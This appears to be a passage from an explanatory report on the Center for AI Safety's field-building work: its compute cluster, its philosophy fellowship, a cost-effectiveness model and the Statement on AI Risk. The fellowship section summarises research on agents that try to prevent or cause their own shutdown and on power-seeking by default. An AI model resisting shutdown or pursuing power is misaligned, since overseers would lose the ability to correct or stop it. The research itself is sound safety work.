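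By November 2026 even this exception had ended, and the Center for AI Safety was accepting no new outside applications. It listed 80 A100s, which provide about 700,000 card-hours a year. That count may also be out of date, since it appears beside the old usage figures. If it is correct and each card still has 80 GB, the cluster has 6,400 GB of GPU memory. One computer science department had more in May 2026, with 8,032 GB across 158 GPUs, according to the University of Chicago's *AI Cluster*.

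CAIS has given no public reason for the change beyond the limited capacity mentioned on the form. One obvious possibility is that it wanted to save money. Open Philanthropy made its exit grant in October 2023, and going from 256 cards to 80 would save about $1.5 million a year at a dollar per card-hour. CAIS probably wasn't forced to cut, though, since it seems to have run a surplus in 2024. It may have wanted more of the cards for its own researchers, or decided that aging A100s were no longer worth the rent.

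Safety researchers have more alternatives than in early 2023. Schmidt Sciences let applicants in its 2026 grant round request either money for computing or time on its own machines. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has assembled £27 million with partners for alignment research, including computing, and has chosen its first 60 grantees. Anthropic gives each researcher in its fellowship program about $15,000 a month for computing, enough to run about 20 A100s nonstop at a dollar per card-hour.

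All of these require a researcher to win a grant or fellowship. Publicly funded national machines are another option in the United States, but about 71 percent of their users from 2014 to 2023 were researchers at the most research-intensive universities, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. CAIS's cluster also favored people at such universities, so its closure may not have changed much for everyone else.

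### A dozen philosophers

The philosophy fellowship was for problems that more computing power wouldn't solve. For example, before engineers can train a system to accept being switched off, someone has to work out what it should want. CAIS reasoned that philosophers are used to imprecise concepts and questions with no clear answers, and could give technical researchers better frameworks.

A dozen academic philosophers took part in the center's seven-month fellowship in 2023, which was paid for from a larger Open Philanthropy grant. Zhang explained in *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* that the program was full-time and that fellows could work on their existing research only if it fit the subject of AI safety. The program accepted doctoral students, postdocs and professors. Visitors included the philosophers Shelly Kagan and Lara Buchak, and the DeepMind safety researchers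 Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah. Halfway through, the fellows posted drafts on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with AI safety researchers, under the title *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* and asked for comments.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* counts 18 papers, the year-end review counts 21, and CAIS now claims more than 25. These totals may all be correct, because philosophy papers can take years to appear and many of the early ones were drafts. The subjects varied widely. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that AI agents built on language models reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, while Jacqueline Harding and three co-authors argued that language models can't replace human participants in research.

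The fellows also tried to interest other philosophers in AI safety. They started three workshops at leading philosophy conferences and received $50,000 for another that would bring philosophers and technical researchers together. Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks edited a special issue on AI safety of *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal, which received more than 30 submissions. The special issue may have been the program's best field-building, since it gave philosophers outside the fellowship a respectable place to publish on the subject.

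### The shutdown problem

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, a draft from October 2023, is about how to design an agent that pursues its goals competently but shuts down when people press a button, and that doesn't try to prevent or cause the press.

Making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button works only while the outcomes are exactly balanced. Suppose the agent doesn't care whether it shuts down today having earned $5 or runs for another year and earns $50. If the second amount rises to $51, an agent that likes money prefers that to $50, so if its preferences are consistent and it can rank every pair of outcomes, it must also prefer the extra year to shutting down. It then has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the second amount drops to $49, it has a reason to press the button itself.

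Thornley's theorems show that agents meeting several innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Patience makes this worse, because an agent that cares more about the distant future will give up more today to control whether it is still running then. People would want patience in an agent that manages long projects.

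Thornley has since tried to solve the problem by dropping the condition that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Many people can't say whether they would rather be a lawyer or a musician, and an extra dollar of salary wouldn't decide it for them. An agent could likewise have no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late, while still preferring $51 to $50 when the shutdown time is the same. Small changes in the amounts would then give it no reason to interfere with the button.

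A common objection is that people or circumstances can exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences, so a capable agent would learn to close those gaps. Thornley had addressed this in a February 2023 draft, *There Are No Coherence Theorems*. It argued that the mathematical results people usually cite don't show this, because an agent can avoid exploitation by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down.

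In 2024 Thornley and collaborators trained simple agents in small simulated grids to choose roughly at random between short and long runs, and to pursue their goals well within each. It isn't known whether this would work for much more capable systems. Still, the idea went from a philosophical argument to an experiment in about a year, which CAIS had hoped the fellowship would make possible.

### Whether most goals lead to power-seeking

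J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, a June 2023 draft, examined a premise behind much of the worry about AI. Bostrom and others had argued that agents with very different final goals would all find it useful to stay alive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. A superintelligent agent might therefore come into conflict with people whatever its goal.

Gallow supposed that an agent's desires were random and asked which choices it would then tend to make. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance. If the agent can have A for certain, B for certain or a coin flip between them, the coin flip is never its best option unless it values A and B equally. Gallow also found that the agent would tend to preserve its desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and to keep its options open.

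As an example of the last of these, an agent might face two doors, one leading to a single outcome and the other to a later choice between two. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the three outcomes, it takes the second door two times out of three. With nine outcomes behind the second door, it takes that door nine times out of ten.

Gallow found no general tendency toward the other things on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument only weakly supports a prediction of catastrophe. One might answer that money and computing power are largely ways of keeping options open, so the tendency to keep options open could by itself provide most of the support the argument needs. Training also doesn't produce random desires, so the danger could be greater or smaller than in the model.

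*Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, defends part of the older view against skepticism of this kind. Tarsney agrees that power is useful for many goals, but finds that one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is stronger if it has a good chance of gaining near-total power, since that would help with almost any goal. The original worry therefore mostly holds for the most capable systems, but is less useful for predicting what weaker ones will do.

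Both fellows' papers later appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, Gallow's under the title *Instrumental Divergence*. CAIS had paid for a paper that weakened one of the main arguments for its concerns, which is some evidence that the fellows were free to reach their own conclusions.

### After the first cohort

Several fellows kept working on AI. Thornley ran his experiments on shutdown after the fellowship, and Robert Long went on to lead Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. It isn't known how many of the dozen would have turned to AI without the fellowship.

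Zhang had said that CAIS would be excited to run the program again the next year if it went well. CAIS called it a success but does not appear to have run a second cohort of philosophers, and it now lists the fellowship among its past projects. CAIS turned to other disciplines. In 2023 it held a three-day workshop on law and AI safety for 20 academics and policymakers, some of whom then founded a consortium of legal scholars. Another workshop, in August 2024, included 14 professors who specialize in computer hardware security.

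In 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) started the AI and Society Fellowship, for scholars in economics, law, international relations and related fields. CAIS described it as building on the philosophers' program and planned a cohort of similar size, in San Francisco from June 1 to August 21. Because the fellowship was less than half as long as the philosophers' program, CAIS asked for a substantial interim result rather than a finished paper. Applicants did not need to have done research on AI, but CAIS preferred people who had already thought about how AI would affect their discipline.

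## What the evidence says about CAIS's influence

In July 2023 CAIS published a cost-effectiveness model it had commissioned to help choose between field-building programs. The model estimates how much extra safety research each program causes per dollar. These estimates depend heavily on guesses, but the assumptions and code are public, so outsiders can see which guesses matter.

### Quality-adjusted research years

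The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand deliberate attacks), done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. CAIS considered trojans ten times as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, so a year of trojan research by the same scientist is worth ten QARYs.

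The model adds up each participant's research over the 60 years after a program starts:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labor × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

It does this twice, once with the program and once without it, and the difference is the program's counterfactual effect.

In the simplest example, a $100,000 program reaches 100 average scientists whose research has nothing to do with safety. Each then spends 1 percent of their working time on adversarial robustness for 60 years. If nobody changes careers or becomes less productive, and later research is worth as much as research today, each scientist produces 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs. Together they produce 60 QARYs for $100,000, or 600 QARYs per $1 million.

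In the full model, research loses 20 percent of its value with each year of delay. Work done eight years from now is then worth about a sixth as much as work done today, and this discount alone would cut the example's 60 years of steady work from 60 QARYs to about 4.5. The reasoning was that new research fields often grow exponentially, so someone who joins when there are three researchers can influence the field far more than someone who joins when there are 300. Even a 30 percent discount was considered plausible. However, some of the most useful safety research may require more advanced AI models, in which case waiting would reduce its value less or even increase it.

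### Cheap socials and expensive courses

| Program | Cost | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
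| Baseline: fund a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: fund a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

By these estimates, a $5,200 evening social produces nearly twice as much research as paying a scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year, even though the scientist is assumed to be ten times as able as the average researcher.

The social ranks first mainly because it costs only about $15 per participant, compared with about $200 for the workshop and $300 for the Trojan Detection Challenge. Many participants are also professors, who have a high weight in the model. Under the model's assumptions, the social changes their research slightly for years, whereas the funded scientist stops doing relevant work when the money runs out.

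CAIS couldn't get 29,000 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) by spending $1 million on conference socials, because only so many attendees want to spend an evening discussing safety. A budget ten times larger would draw few additional people. Workshops and prizes can make use of more money, so the model's builders suggested running several kinds of program at once.

MLSS did worse than either baseline. Its students were years away from doing research, so the discount lowered the estimated value of their work. The estimate was also based on the assumption that the course would change the relevance of their later work only a little, which is plausible because most of the students were already interested in safety.

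The comparison between programs for students and those for professionals depends on how heavily future benefits are discounted. Before the adjustments for discounting, productivity and people leaving AI, the undergraduate stipends were more than three times as cost-effective as the trojan challenge. After the adjustments, the challenge was slightly more cost-effective. The discount used was steep, and a lower one would make the student programs look better.

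### Where the numbers came from

The numbers for relevance are the weakest. The builders asked people who had experience with the programs what participants worked on before and after, and combined the answers with CAIS's own ratings of each subject. For the trojan challenge, they assumed that the average relevance of entrants' later research rose from 5.05 to 5.15, a change nobody had measured. That average excluded engineers, whom they expected not to change subject. The builders described most of their assumptions as quick, second-hand guesses.

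CAIS also modeled a hypothetical competition on making AI systems averse to seeking power. It resembled the trojan challenge but offered $15,000 less in prizes, and CAIS rated the relevance of its subject at 100 instead of 10. Its estimated benefit was 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the trojan challenge. More generally, CAIS acknowledged that two plausible views of relevance could produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

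One reader of the code calculated that the model's estimate for the social was about 0.5 QARYs per attendee. Half a year of research is a lot to get from one evening, and the reader wondered whether CAIS knew of a particularly valuable collaboration that had started there. Another reader asked how the builders had estimated the number of people whom the events won over to safety research. The builders explained their method, agreed that it was far from perfect, and said they would want to survey participants before and after future events.

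They also argued that the ranking of the programs was more reliable than the totals, because the assumed effect on participants' research differed only about twofold between programs, while the cost per participant differed about twentyfold. The questioner replied that the ranking would change if a workshop persuaded 100 times as many people as a social. This seems right, because it was only a guess that the programs had similar effects.

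Still, the social is so cheap that it could match the scientist baseline even if its estimated benefit were cut sharply. It would have to produce only about 0.9 QARYs in total, or six hours of average research from each of 300 attendees, which one good conversation could easily lead to. To match the same baseline, MLSS would have to be about nine times as effective as the model assumed.

The builders recommended that future evaluations compare participants' research records before and after a program with those of similar researchers who didn't take part. CAIS doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. Its *Field Building Projects* describes current and past programs but gives no results. A study of the 2022 workshop would be fairly cheap, because the authors' later papers are public.

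It also isn't known how much CAIS used the model. CAIS held more socials, which is consistent with the results. But it then launched SafeBench, with even larger prizes, although in the model a workshop with $75,000 less prize money was about twice as cost-effective as the real one. Schmidt Sciences' funding may have made cost less of a concern.

### Papers, citations and "safetywashing"

By CAIS's count, the 109 papers that its compute cluster had supported by the end of 2024 averaged about 37 citations each. Citations show that other researchers noticed the work, but not that it made AI safer.

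CAIS's own researchers have given a reason for caution. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They combined a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to score as less safe. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on a standard set of photographs.

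| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognizing unusually difficult photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safety training | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
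| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first three benchmarks in the table were at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test. About half of all the safety benchmarks had this problem. The researchers call it "safetywashing" to present gains on such benchmarks as progress on safety. Hendrycks had helped create both ETHICS and ImageNet-A, so CAIS was also criticizing its own co-founder's work.

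These results also raise a problem for the QARY, which uses adversarial robustness as its standard of relevance. Scores on some robustness benchmarks, including ImageNet-A and older tests with altered text, correlate closely with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks does not. Under the QARY's definition, a scientist could earn a full QARY by improving a model's score on ImageNet-A, even if the next larger model would have reached the same score.

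The correlations also have limits. Truthfulness still matters even though more capable models are better at it, and Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. The WMDP result is almost inevitable, since a model that knows more about biology in general will usually know more that is useful for weapons. A developer could also get an excellent score by releasing a very weak model.

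The paper suggests that researchers sometimes present capability work as safety work to attract grants. CAIS's prizes and free computing cluster give them the same incentive. Some of the papers on general model performance that used the cluster may be examples, though nobody seems to have checked how many of the cluster's papers would pass CAIS's own test.

Other institutions' use of a benchmark is more informative than its citation count. According to the Center for AI Safety, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes relied on HarmBench, a set of standard tests for attacks on language models, when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. But CAIS researchers helped build HarmBench, so this is mainly a success for CAIS's own research rather than its field-building. Anthropic's use of Cybench is closer to a field-building success, though Cybench's creators might well have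 built it without the chance of a SafeBench prize.

### Alumni and outside reviews

No public record has surfaced of how many MLSS graduates, or students from the later courses, went on to safety research. The philosophers are easier to track because there were only a dozen and they publish under their own names. Even a full list of alumni jobs would be hard to interpret, since many of the students would probably have worked on safety anyway. CAIS could learn more by comparing the careers of students it barely admitted to MLSS with those of applicants it barely rejected. It rejected more than 300 people, which should include enough close cases for the comparison.

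There also appears to be no independent evaluation from 2025 or 2026 of CAIS's field-building. Funders' decisions are the closest substitute, but they are hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for its exit grant, and the evaluators who advised Jaan Tallinn judged only the value of an additional dollar, so an effective organization with plenty of other money could rate poorly.

### The Statement on AI Risk

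The QARY assigns no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so it leaves out most of the effect of CAIS's best-known project, the *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed in May 2023 that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The statement included no probability, cause or policy proposal, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the statement's preamble was more than twice as long as the statement itself.

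According to the preamble, the aims were to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge, so that experts who took these risks seriously would know that many others did too.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed the AI extinction statement, along with Bill Gates, US congressman Ted Lieu and several Chinese professors. *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* notes that executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

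Governments responded quickly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking very carefully at the risk, and about a week later Britain announced it would host a summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. CAIS deserves only part of the credit, because ChatGPT had been out for six months, an open letter in March had called for a pause in training large models, and Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. But the statement was unusually easy for politicians to quote, since it was a single sentence signed by so many eminent people.

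The Center for AI Safety says its Action Fund successfully lobbied for $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute by organizing a bipartisan letter from members of Congress. The Action Fund also lobbied for California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed.

### Objections to the focus on extinction

Many researchers thought the statement emphasized the wrong problem. AI systems were already helping to make unfair decisions about loans and jobs, spreading false information and making surveillance cheaper. These harms have identifiable victims, while nobody can calculate the probability of extinction with any confidence. Attention and money are limited, and a warning about extinction can easily draw them away from less dramatic problems. The warning may also help AI companies, because it makes their products sound very powerful and an executive could sign it without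 changing anything.

Hendrycks answered in the press release that governments and companies should deal with both immediate risks, including misinformation and malicious use, and the possibility that future systems threaten human existence. He compared this to preparing for pandemics before COVID-19. Some of the work helps with both. For example, better defenses against jailbreaks would make it harder for criminals to misuse today's models and for terrorists to misuse later ones. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a researcher who spends a year studying power-seeking in AI can't spend it on discrimination in hiring. But it would be odd to ignore a risk of extinction merely because it is hard to estimate.

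Many of the statement's signatories were academics with no AI product to sell, which weakens the argument that it was good publicity for AI companies. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of extinction. A slowdown would cost these companies money, which makes publicity a less likely motive, although they lose little by calling for one until it happens.

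Another objection is that a few wealthy donors could influence which problems count as AI safety. Two of CAIS's funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, and both belong to, or have long supported, a fairly small network of people who worry about existential risk. Students and professors who wanted stipends or computing power would have good reason to agree with the donors. Donors could have this influence without giving CAIS orders, because they can choose organizations that already share their views.

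The available evidence doesn't suggest that the investors paid CAIS to stay silent about Anthropic. Hendrycks accused the company in November 2026 of having no safety plan. CAIS also paid philosophers who disagreed with parts of its case for concern. But neither fact shows that CAIS would have chosen the same priorities with different donors. Outsiders also can't check for other conflicts of interest, because so much of CAIS's recent income comes from unnamed sources.

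### Hendrycks's positions in late 2026

Hendrycks has recently become more confrontational. At a New York Times conference that November, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs, according to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He would exempt narrow systems, such as those that predict protein structures or produce speech. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while working to make them more reliable and secure. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years. The moderator said Hendrycks had stopped advising several AI companies only hours earlier.

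Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". This is a serious concern if small groups can train dangerous models on ordinary hardware, but less so for the largest training runs, which take place in data centers that are hard to hide. A pause might need stricter monitoring over time, as better methods reduce the computing required.

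In *Suicidal Compassion*, published two months earlier, Hendrycks (2026) criticized utilitarians at AI companies. Utilitarians believe that people should maximize total well-being, whoever or whatever experiences it. Hendrycks warned that some utilitarians imagine a universe full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to achieve it. The criticism was awkward for CAIS because utilitarian ideas have long influenced effective altruism, the movement through which CAIS found many of its first students.

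Hendrycks's advocacy could make field-building harder. In 2022 CAIS designed a course to avoid putting off machine-learning researchers with talk of extinction. Hendrycks now wants to stop some of those researchers from training their next models, so an engineer at OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to join a CAIS program. But the statement may also have made safety research more respectable, and company leaders' own calls for a slowdown make a pause seem less eccentric than it would have in 2022.

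No known survey measures how researchers see CAIS's advocacy. CAIS counted more than 70 academic researchers and 120 employees of leading AI companies among the supporters of SB 1047, so its political work didn't alienate everyone, but a list of supporters can't show how many others it did alienate.
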